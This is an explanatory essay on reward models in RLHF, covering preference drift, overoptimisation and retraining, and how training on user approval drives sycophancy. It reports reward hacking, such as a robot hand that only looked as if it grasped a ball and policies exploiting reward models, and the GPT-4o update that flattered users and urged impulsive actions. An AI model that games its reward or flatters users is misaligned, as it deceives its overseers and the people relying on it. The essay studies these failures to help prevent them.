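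Developers can also undo changes, which these organisms can't. *The evolution of reversible plasticity in stable environments* (Walasek, Panchanathan and Frankenhuis, 2025) simulates organisms that can. They often undid changes even though the environment never changed during their lives, because early cues had sometimes misled them. When they inherited a fairly confident starting estimate, undoing was most common with moderately reliable cues, because organisms rarely departed from that estimate when cues were poor and were rarely misled when cues were excellent. Most user feedback is presumably moderately reliable, so being able to reverse an update has some value even if preferences turn out to be stable.

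All of these models assume that evolution has already adapted the organism to how reliable its cues are and how often its environment changes, whereas a developer has to estimate both.

### One switch is enough

Preferences can also change suddenly. In *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that keeps written notes on what each user likes. If a user asks for their favourite drink and the notes don't cover drinks, the assistant asks before acting. But if the notes list Coke and the user has since switched to Sprite, the assistant brings Coke without asking, because nothing in its notes shows that the preference has changed.

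One paper compares how many mistakes two assistants make over $T$ tasks for a user whose preferences switch at most $S$ times. If an assistant never uses feedback after acting, its number of mistakes grows in proportion to $T$, even if $S$ is 1. If it corrects its notes after the first mistake following each switch, the number grows only with $S$. For example, if a user switches drinks after 100 of 1,000 orders, both assistants get the first 100 right. The one without feedback then gets up to 900 wrong, and the one with feedback gets 1 wrong.

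Asking questions solves a different problem, which is not knowing a preference to begin with. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 tasks are ambiguous in this way. Two well-chosen questions with four possible answers each cut the chance of a mistake on such a task to at most 1 in 16, or about 12 mistakes across the 200 tasks. Liang and colleagues show that an assistant needs both kinds of feedback to keep its total mistakes low.

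The proof assumes that feedback reveals the right action. In the tracking model, this means that corrections have no noise or bias, so the best gain is 1 and the assistant accepts every correction in full. Real corrections are less clear. A user who complains about a long answer may have been in a hurry that day, and an assistant that rewrote its notes after every complaint would keep changing its behavior. The growth in proportion to $T$ also depends on the switch leaving a sizeable share of tasks still to come. If a user switches drinks on the last day, a fixed assistant loses very little.

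The assistant in this study changes only its notes, so the theorem supports learning from users but doesn't show that a shared reward model needs retraining. For example, if one person starts to prefer Sprite, the assistant only needs to add a note about that person.

### Experiments with simulated drift

Two other projects tested systems on preferences that the researchers changed themselves. In *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026), the system summarises product reviews for a particular shopper. It estimates how much the shopper cares about each of ten aspects of beauty products, picks review sentences to match, and adjusts its estimates after the shopper scores the summary. The researchers simulated a shopper whose interest moved gradually from one aspect to another.

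The system followed with a lag, and its recovery depended on how it picked sentences. A version that included some randomness gradually shifted its estimate to the new aspect, while one that always picked the top-scoring sentences recovered only weakly. A system that shows people only what it already predicts they want gets little feedback on anything else. Roy and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the system's accumulated shortfall. That limit rises with the total amount that preferences change. They caution that this doesn't prove that the system recovers the shopper's true preferences.

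Their results also show that the gain from updating depends heavily on the starting estimate. When the system began with no knowledge of a simulated shopper whose tastes stayed fixed, updating raised a measure of how well the sentences matched those tastes from 0.10 to 0.40. In another test, the system began with a profile that was built from a real shopper's past reviews and was already very close to the target. A hundred rounds of updating raised the average feedback score by less than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

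*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. A small reward model learned each person's tastes and chose which of four answers to show. To simulate drift, the researchers then reversed some people's ratings, so that a person's favourite answer became the lowest rated. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

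| Share of users inverted | Frozen | Updated | Updated with PEARL | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.664 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.604 | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.541 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.480 | 0.621 | 0.667 | 0.537 |

When three quarters of users had their ratings inverted, the frozen model did worse than choosing at random. It also did slightly worse than the updated models when no ratings had changed, presumably because it still had something to learn about these users at the start.

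A user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones still cares about accuracy. The paper's method, PEARL, therefore updates selectively. When a prediction is surprisingly wrong, it becomes less certain only about the features involved in that mistake, and then tries more varied answers. In terms of the tracking model, it uses a high gain for preferences that seem to have changed and a low gain for the rest. Discarding all the older data worked badly. When half the users had their preferences inverted, the best of three versions that relied only on recent interactions scored 0.560, compared with 0.601 for a model that simply kept updating.

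These figures probably overstate the benefit of updating. The feedback was unbiased by construction because it was each user's own rating, inverted or not. The models also went through the same interactions ten times. After one pass, with half the users inverted, the ordinary updated model scored 0.541, the same as the frozen one. Inverting a user's ratings is also far more drastic than the partial changes that motivate PEARL, though Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy report an advantage for their method under less abrupt drift too.

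Updating can even do worse than random choice if the system never experiments. A smaller simulation inverted the preferences of all ten users over ten fixed options. The ordinary updated model kept choosing the options it had previously rated highest and scored 0.711, compared with 0.776 for random choice and 0.848 for PEARL. The tracking model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a reading arrives every period whatever the system does. To get such readings, a developer may have to show some users answers that the reward model predicts they will dislike.

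### Measuring the real speed of change

The researchers chose how fast preferences drift in these experiments. To apply the results to a deployed assistant, a developer needs to know how quickly its users' preferences change, and public data on this are scarce. Of five well-known preference datasets that Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy compare, only PRISM and OpenAssistant record which person gave which ratings. The typical OpenAssistant contributor made fewer than five contributions. Chatbot Arena, the largest of the five, collects anonymous votes.

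Measuring how fast preferences change requires knowing who gave each rating and having the same person judge the same answers again later. Keswani and colleagues collected repeat judgments in their kidney-allocation study, but only on moral choices and over about two weeks.

Longer gaps would help to separate noise from drift. If someone's preference follows a random walk and each rating has noise variance $r$, the expected squared difference between two ratings $t$ periods apart is

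$$2r + qt$$

To measure how fast preferences change, a developer could ask some users to rate the same pair of answers again after a week, some after three months and some after a year. Noise adds the same amount to the difference between the two ratings however long the gap, while drift adds more as the gap grows. If the differences are no larger after a year than after a week, preferences have hardly moved. A constant bias cancels out when the developer subtracts one rating from the other, so even feedback that is too biased to train on could be used for this test. Companies with millions of account holders could run it fairly cheaply.

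### Preferences, facts, tasks and users

Feedback can also change when nobody's preferences have. Suppose a software library renames a function. Users still want code that runs, but code that uses the old name no longer does. A reward model that learned to favour the old name will be wrong until enough complaints arrive to retrain it. A reward model that runs the code or reads the current documentation can give the right score immediately, with no change to its weights. New facts are therefore a reason to give a reward model up-to-date information, but only a weak reason to retrain it on user feedback.

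Tasks change too. If programmers who used an assistant for quick fixes begin giving it whole projects, they may start asking for longer explanations, though each of them might still want a short answer to a quick question. A reward model that takes the task into account can handle the new mix of tasks without an update, unless the projects are unlike anything in its training data. In that case it needs new examples, which paid annotators could supply before the next release.

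A change in who uses the product is easy to mistake for preference drift. Suppose that 80% of professionals and 30% of students prefer short answers. If professionals fall from 70% of users to 40%, the overall share who prefer short answers drops from 65% to 50%, although nobody has changed their mind. Updating a shared reward model to follow the average would give professionals longer answers, which most of them don't want. The developer can check for this by comparing feedback over time within each group and for the same kind of task.

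A reward model with information about the user can avoid much of the problem. When Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy removed that information from PEARL, its score with half the users' preferences inverted fell from 0.641 to 0.612, because it could no longer distinguish the users whose preferences had changed from the rest.

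## Does retraining repair a reward model's errors?

A reward model can fail even if nobody's preferences change, because training favours any response that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives length as an example. If the longer answer was always better in the comparison data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, well past the point where an annotator would prefer them.

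*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that high accuracy on the original data doesn't protect a reward model from distribution shift. The obvious repair is to have people judge the policy's new responses and retrain the reward model with their judgments.

### From Pong to weekly retraining

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues found early evidence that this repair is necessary. They trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots, using a reward model that learned from choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Normally, the agent kept playing while a person compared clips of its recent play, and the reward model kept learning from the answers. The team asked for comparisons throughout training, though less often as it went on.

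"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a test in which the reward model was trained only on comparisons from the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to volleys that repeated the same sequence forever. A beginner at Pong misses most balls, so the early clips presumably showed many lost points and few winning shots. Human error can't explain the result, because a program that knew the true score answered the comparisons in this test.

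Bai and colleagues looked for the same weakness in language models. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. Both reward models gave the policy similar scores for the first 150,000 or so training samples. After that, the one it was training against scored it higher than the other did. (This test can miss errors that both reward models share.)

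"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes a weekly retraining cycle meant to supply more high-quality responses. The team suspected that its data contained too few of these for the reward model to tell good responses from very good ones. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best current policies, and the team added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies. Because RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, the team served several versions of the policy to the crowdworkers at once.

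Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the original data alone, but it also had about 20% more data and better training settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test with two policies. One was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. The other was trained on the same number, split evenly among the original data, comparisons of responses that a reward model had picked from several drafts, and comparisons of responses from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data, so the improvement came from which responses people had compared.

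Weekly retraining did not make the reward model reliable on every kind of response. The final version predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the original kind of response but only 67% on the weekly policies' responses, which were better and harder to tell apart. Crowdworkers' ratings of the policies also did not match the reward model's predictions.

One error came from the question crowdworkers were asked. To collect harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had them provoke the assistant and pick the *more harmful* of two replies. Some early policies then recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The data contained many replies to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests, and collecting more data in the same way would not have fixed this. The team partly corrected the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to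 ask crowdworkers for the best reply in future.

### A formula for overoptimisation

Gao and colleagues measured how quickly training against a fixed reward model stops helping. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then trained policies against these smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

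They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the two. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ reflects how much true reward the policy gains as it moves, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. With the made-up values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the true reward peaks at about 3.1 when $d$ is about 10.3. By $d = 28$ the policy is no better than when it started, although its score from the smaller reward model may still be rising.

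A KL penalty did not help much here. It kept policies closer to their starting point, but at any given distance the true reward was the same with or without it, so the penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Retraining should do more. Suppose that a developer covers the same distance in $k$ equal rounds and fits a new reward model before each. Every round then contributes the reward for a distance of $d/k$, and the total is

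$$R_k(d) = k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With four rounds, each round covers a distance of 2.5 and adds about 1.8 to the true reward, for a total of about 7.25. Retraining adds $\beta d \log k$, or about 4.2, and more than doubles the true reward. It helps because each new reward model is trained on the policy's latest responses, so the policy has to move away from them again before the model's errors become serious.

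Gao and colleagues derived this result without testing it. It assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds. In the example, ten rounds give a true reward of 10, which is what the policy would earn if $\beta$ were zero. A hundred rounds give 16.9, but retraining can't do better than removing the errors altogether. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when each round covers too short a distance.

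Retraining does not change the $\alpha$ term, so it does not reduce the loss from ordinary noise. Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, with a variance of 4 for quality and 1 for noise. Choosing responses that score one point higher then raises their true quality by only 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8 points, on average. The other 0.2 points are noise, however familiar the responses are to the reward model. In practice, retraining might reduce this loss too if the developer keeps adding data, because the reward model's scores should become less noisy. Gao and colleagues found that more data generally led to better policies, but that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A developer who retrains on only each week's new comparisons could easily have too few.

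### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining directly. They also used a gold model, with 7 billion parameters, in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models that learned from the gold model had 70 million or 160 million.

Each experiment had four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions and the gold model chose the better of each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model on these choices and then trained a policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated nearly every experiment eight times with different random seeds. They also varied three parts of the procedure.

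| Choice | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons for the reward model | Latest round; all rounds pooled; a sample from every round | Pooling worked best, and sampling did slightly better than using the latest round |
| Reward used in training | Latest reward model; mean or lowest score from all of them; one model with their averaged weights | Little difference with small reward models; the mean and lowest scores improved most with larger ones |
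| Starting policy | Original; last round's; a blend of last round's starting and final policies | The original was most robust, the blend improved steadily, and last round's policy did worst |

Retraining greatly reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 (a distance $d$ of about 14). By the fourth round, policies that started from the original policy stayed above zero even at larger distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every setup tested.

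This comparison unfairly favors pooling, because by the fourth round the pooled reward model had four times as much data as the one trained only on the latest round. But the reward model trained only on the latest round had the same amount of data each round and still led to a much better policy in round four than in round one, so the fresh responses themselves helped.

The starting policy mattered because a better reward model often couldn't undo what a policy had learned from a worse one. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average true reward did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Long training had also made their responses less varied, which left fewer distinct responses for the new reward model to score. Blending helped on average but did not fix the worst cases.

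*TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes a similar problem in direct preference optimisation, a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Each round's policy usually becomes the reference policy for the next, so errors it has learned from noisy comparisons carry over and can grow from round to round.

Restarting from the original policy avoids this but discards the previous round's training. That is practical for a developer who releases a few versions a year. It would be much harder at Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, so developers who update this often may have to forgo the most robust option.

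Average scores can also overstate how much retraining repairs. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores from the gold model and the learned one, and found that the mismatch grew again at large distances in every round. Errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most because training makes those responses more common.

Ideally, retraining would eventually reach a reward model that it no longer changes. The developer would train a policy against it, collect comparisons of that policy's responses, refit, and get the same reward model back. Wolf and colleagues cite a theorem that guarantees steady progress towards such a reward model under certain conditions. One is that a small change in the reward model must cause only a small change in the policy's responses. RLHF often breaks this condition, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle.

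### When the labeller is wrong

In both sets of experiments, the gold model's scores were correct by definition, so the feedback had none of the errors that human raters make when they are tired or flattered. Retraining brought the learned reward model closer to this fixed standard, which is good evidence that retraining repairs errors caused by distribution shift. Because the feedback was unbiased, the experiments don't show whether retraining also repairs errors caused by biased feedback.

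Gao and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the judges can't see the difference, they will approve of the trick in every new round, and the reward model will favor it with increasing confidence. This error is the bias $b$ in the earlier calculation about tracking preferences, and it remains however often the developer updates the model.

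*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested what happens when the bias is in the comparisons from the start. In each round, the best policy so far wrote four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked them. The researchers added the rankings to the old data, trained a new reward model, and trained the original policy against it. In early rounds, the bias spread rapidly to nearly all responses. Later rounds curbed the bias, but the policy's quality also improved less.

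The bias weakened because new comparisons diluted the data that had taught it to the reward model, which could happen without anyone noticing the bias. A comparison teaches a reward model about a trait only if one response has the trait and the other doesn't. If half of all responses are biased, half of randomly chosen pairs differ in this way, but if 95% are biased, fewer than 10% do. The best policy was biased nearly all the time, so most of the new pairs contained two biased responses.

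Even a judge who notices a bias cannot vote against it when both responses share it. A developer who wants retraining to remove a widespread fault therefore needs some responses without it, perhaps from older policies. This is another reason to collect comparisons from several versions at once.

Retraining can fail even when researchers know which faults to target. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) covers policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. Patterns that the reward model favoured came to appear in most responses, and even in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviours they had found, but policies still learned to exploit it. Its accuracy on test comparisons was 78.48% before retraining and 78.61% after, so a developer could have learned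 little about the problem from that figure alone.

Keeping the reward model and adding separate penalties worked better. The researchers' system looked for suspicious patterns during training and updated the penalties as new patterns appeared, which allowed longer training and produced better responses. Cursor's engineers did something similar by hand when they changed the reward to stop Composer's exploits. Both methods can penalise a pattern only after it appears in the policy's responses.

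It isn't clear why retraining worked so much better for Wolf and colleagues. Their gold model was itself a reward model, and its preferences may have been easier for another reward model to learn than human preferences. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that updating the policy and reward model together reduces distribution shift, but that the two can settle into a new form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

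### Cheaper and faster updates

Pooling all past comparisons gets more expensive with every round. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, propose a method that uses each comparison once and then discards it. Leaving out some details, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, H_t^{-1} g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the reward model's adjustable parameters, $g_t$ is the direction in which the latest comparison would change them, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The matrix $H_t$ is a running summary of how much earlier comparisons have revealed about each parameter, so a new comparison moves well-established parameters only a little and uncertain ones more. Each update takes the same amount of time, whereas a full refit takes longer as the data grow.

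With Llama-3-8B as the base, the method reached 70.43% accuracy in 1,489 seconds, compared with 69.82% in 4,982 seconds for standard training. With Qwen2.5-7B, it reached 67.11% in 1,325 seconds, compared with 67.25% in 4,701. The differences in accuracy are about as large as the variation between runs, so the method's advantage is that training took less than a third of the time.

The method has two limits in a deployed system. It adjusts only the reward model's last layer, so it may not help if the policy's new responses differ in ways that the earlier layers don't represent. And because $H_t$ keeps growing, each new comparison has less effect than the one before. That is sensible if preferences are stable, but after enough updates, the reward model would respond very slowly to preference drift. Li and colleagues took their comparisons from existing datasets, so their experiments did not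 test either situation.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating the policy as well as the reward model after every 64 choices between responses. A larger reward model, trained on human feedback, made the choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the best version of the method matched a policy whose reward model was trained only once, on 200,000 choices between the original policy's responses.

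Earlier methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change. If the reward model gives one response an 80% chance of beating another, ordinary training pushes the first up with a strength of 0.3 and the second down with the same strength. The new method adds a small constant to the upward push and subtracts it from the downward push. With a constant of 0.05, the upward push becomes 0.35 and the downward push 0.25.

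Part of the tenfold saving came from choosing more informative pairs of responses to compare. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of two responses would be preferred. The system asked for a comparison of the pair on which these predictions varied most. If the prompt asks for the sentiment of a sentence, comparing "Positive" with "Positive sentiment" reveals nothing because the answers are the same, so "Positive" against "Neutral" is a more useful comparison. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler version with three reward models, and it made results worse on some tasks.

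Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices would achieve what otherwise takes a billion. The projection extrapolates from experiments that stopped at 200,000 choices, and nobody has run the larger test. The model that supplied the choices also judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit that model's quirks would have counted as a success.

Asking about uncertain responses is also harder with real users, who want a good answer more than one that is useful for training. After release, Li and colleagues suggest showing users the highest-scoring response alongside another that also scores well but differs from it.

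Other methods try to keep the reward model current without retraining all of it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes full retraining in every round as too expensive. It instead gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activity, which changes as the policy does, and trains only a small added component to use that information. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) proposes improving the reward model on the policy's own latest responses at every training step. This could save a lot of human effort, but the survey on reward hacking notes that self-generated rewards often fail to produce a reliable judge and that human comparisons are still necessary.

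### Repair without users

A developer can correct for some distribution shift with the comparisons it already has. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes refitting the reward model as the policy changes, giving more weight to old responses that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. A response that is now five times as likely counts roughly five times as much. Refitting occasionally, rather than after each policy update, was enough to beat standard methods on summarisation and chatbot tasks. But the developer must know how likely the original policy was to write each old response, and reweighting can't supply judgements of responses unlike any in the old data.

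None of the repairs in this section, including Anthropic's weekly cycle, depended on feedback from the public. If the policy's weights stay fixed after release, training no longer pushes its responses away from what the reward model has seen, though users may still bring unfamiliar prompts. Overoptimisation is therefore a strong reason to retrain the reward model while the policy is still training, but a weak reason to retrain it on users' feedback. A developer who keeps training the policy after release has to keep retraining the reward model too, and the quality of users' judgements then matters a great deal.

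## Does learning from user approval produce sycophancy?

People often like to hear that they are right. If users reward agreement, a reward model that learns from their reactions will favour it too, however often the developer retrains it. The result is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users when accuracy or their interests call for something else. An assistant should still agree with a user who is right.

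### How training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when training against a reward model makes a policy more likely to endorse a false belief. The analysis starts with a prompt in which the user states or implies something false. The policy sometimes agrees and sometimes corrects the user, and the reward model scores each response. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its score, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Agreement therefore becomes more common if agreeing responses have larger exponentials on average than correcting ones.

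Let $A$ be 1 for a response that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Let $\pi_0$ be the starting policy, $\pi_s$ the trained policy, and $s$ the strength of optimisation, which is the inverse of the KL weight $\beta$ in the training objective given earlier. The change in the rate of agreement is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(A,\, e^{s r}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{s r}\right]}$$

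The numerator is the covariance between agreeing and the exponential of the score, measured on the starting policy's responses. The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the covariance determines whether training makes agreement more or less common.

Suppose that 30% of the starting policy's responses agree with the user's mistake, and that the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0.5 for correcting the mistake. At an optimization strength of 1, the covariance between agreement and the exponential of the reward is 0.22, and the average exponential is 1.97. Dividing the first by the second gives an increase of 11 percentage points, so agreement rises to 41%. Agreement would reach 76% at a strength of 4 and 98% at a strength of 10, which corresponds to a KL weight of 0.1.

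Training has less to amplify if the starting policy rarely agrees with the mistake. With the same scores and a starting rate of 1%, agreement reaches only 7% at strength 4.

Under weak training, agreement rises or falls depending on whether agreeing responses or corrections have the higher average score. Under stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average, and Shapira and colleagues show that the direction of the change can reverse. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 98% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 2% score 3. Corrections have a much higher average score, so at strength 1 agreement falls from 30% to 18%. At strength 4 it rises to 96%, because training has shifted most of the probability to the few agreeing responses that score 3. A developer who examined only the lightly trained policy would wrongly expect stronger training to reduce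 agreement.

### Where the gap in scores comes from

The reward model learns a preference for agreement from people's choices, and optimisation amplifies it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward gap of 0.5 means that a judge picks the agreeing response over the correction about 62% of the time. This fairly mild preference among judges can produce a policy that agrees with the mistake 76% or 98% of the time.

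Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one create this gap. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap depends on the average log-odds of agreement winning such a comparison, which isn't the same as how often it wins. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the tenth is so bad that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but its average score is slightly lower than correction's.

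Judges might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, even when they know the user is wrong. They might also share the user's mistake. This second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that feedback from prompt writers produces more sycophantic policies than feedback from independent judges. If they are right, learning from users instead of annotators would increase sycophancy, because users nearly always judge answers to their own questions.

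### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the gap is using factual questions to which they had added a user's doubt or mistaken guess. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that it can. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the responses.

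The reward models scored agreeing responses higher on average than corrective ones for roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?". The reward models scored corrective responses higher on the remaining prompts, so training a policy on these scores should make it more accurate there.

The team tested that prediction by having a policy write several responses to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. As the number of responses grew, the selected ones became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same policy was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

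The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The instructions to support the user may also have produced a warmer style, and a reward model could have been scoring warmth instead of agreement. The reward models were also small, at most about 7 billion parameters.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar weakness and large differences between reward models. It adds a user's wrong suggestion to questions on which a reward model prefers the right answer. On one set of mathematics questions, the five models tested switched to the wrong answer 25% to 87% of the time. On a set of general-knowledge questions, they switched 12% to 58% of the time. A developer's choice of reward model can therefore matter a great deal, even before users rate any answers.

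### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda$ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{sr}$ over the starting policy's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its corrections. In the worked case at strength 4, these are 54.6 and 7.39, so the penalty is 0.5. This exactly cancels agreement's lead, so the policy still agrees 30% of the time. The team proved that this policy is the closest in KL divergence to the result of ordinary training among all policies that agree no more than the starting policy does. The penalty should therefore preserve most of training's other benefits.

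The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a policy that was sycophantic before training stays as sycophantic as it was. The developer must also recognise that a user's belief is false and that a response endorses it. A response can endorse a belief by omission, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made selected responses less sycophantic.

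*One Bias After Another* gives some reason for caution about trying to remove sycophancy from reward models. It reports an attempt to remove the part of each model's internal activity that distinguishes agreement from disagreement. On one set of questions, this cut one model's rate of switching to the user's wrong answer from 36.5% to 16%. On the mathematics questions, it raised another model's rate from 75.6% to 88.7%.

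Continual updating makes the penalty harder to maintain, because the right value depends on the reward model's current scores. If a month of feedback widens agreement's lead in the worked case from 0.5 to 0.8, the old penalty leaves a lead of 0.3, and agreement reaches 59% at strength 4. The developer would have to recalculate the penalty after every update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed assistant is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

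Besides the new reward signal based on users' ratings, the update included changes involving memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believed the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It added that users' stored memories can make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that they do so broadly.

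Adding a reward signal based on user ratings can produce sycophancy even if the original signal stays the same. In an invented example, the original signal scores a frank answer 0.5 points higher than a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If ratings make up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer leads by 0.25 points, but at 30% the flattering answer leads by the same amount.

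OpenAI's checks before release were mostly positive. The model did well on offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release checks didn't include a test for it. It chose the positive results over the testers' impressions and released the model.

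The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers are better.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began rolling back the update, which took about 24 hours. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process.

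The case supports the claim that user approval can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't separate the effect of approval from the effects of the other changes. It is also weak evidence against live learning, because this was an ordinary release with fixed weights. Freezing the reward between releases would not have prevented the problem, since OpenAI added the ratings signal while preparing a release. Having a fixed earlier version to go back to made the mistake much easier to undo.

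OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two posts on the episode, attributes the sycophancy to an excessive focus on short-term feedback. The company said it would change how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction carried heavy weight.

### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study at Meta, gives cleaner evidence because it compares models that differ only in how much their training rewarded approval. As its measure of approval, the study used the Love reaction, a heart that people can attach to a message from Meta's assistant. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict how likely a response was to get a heart.

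They then trained three versions of a policy, giving the Love model a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three versions also used reward models for helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The table combines results from that trial with offline scores for helpfulness and safety.

| Measure | No Love reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
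|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, whereas the changes in tone and helpfulness affected the far larger number of messages that nobody reacted to. The smaller increase is also uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%.

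Users often gave a heart to close a conversation warmly, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy therefore learned to write endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who were still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version not trained on them.

Han and colleagues describe the main change as a more positive, bubbly tone. They didn't measure whether the policy agreed more often with false claims, so the study shows that training on approval can reduce quality, but not that it produces sycophancy in the strict sense. They also found that the Love model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, which suggests that the reward would do little to prevent sycophancy.

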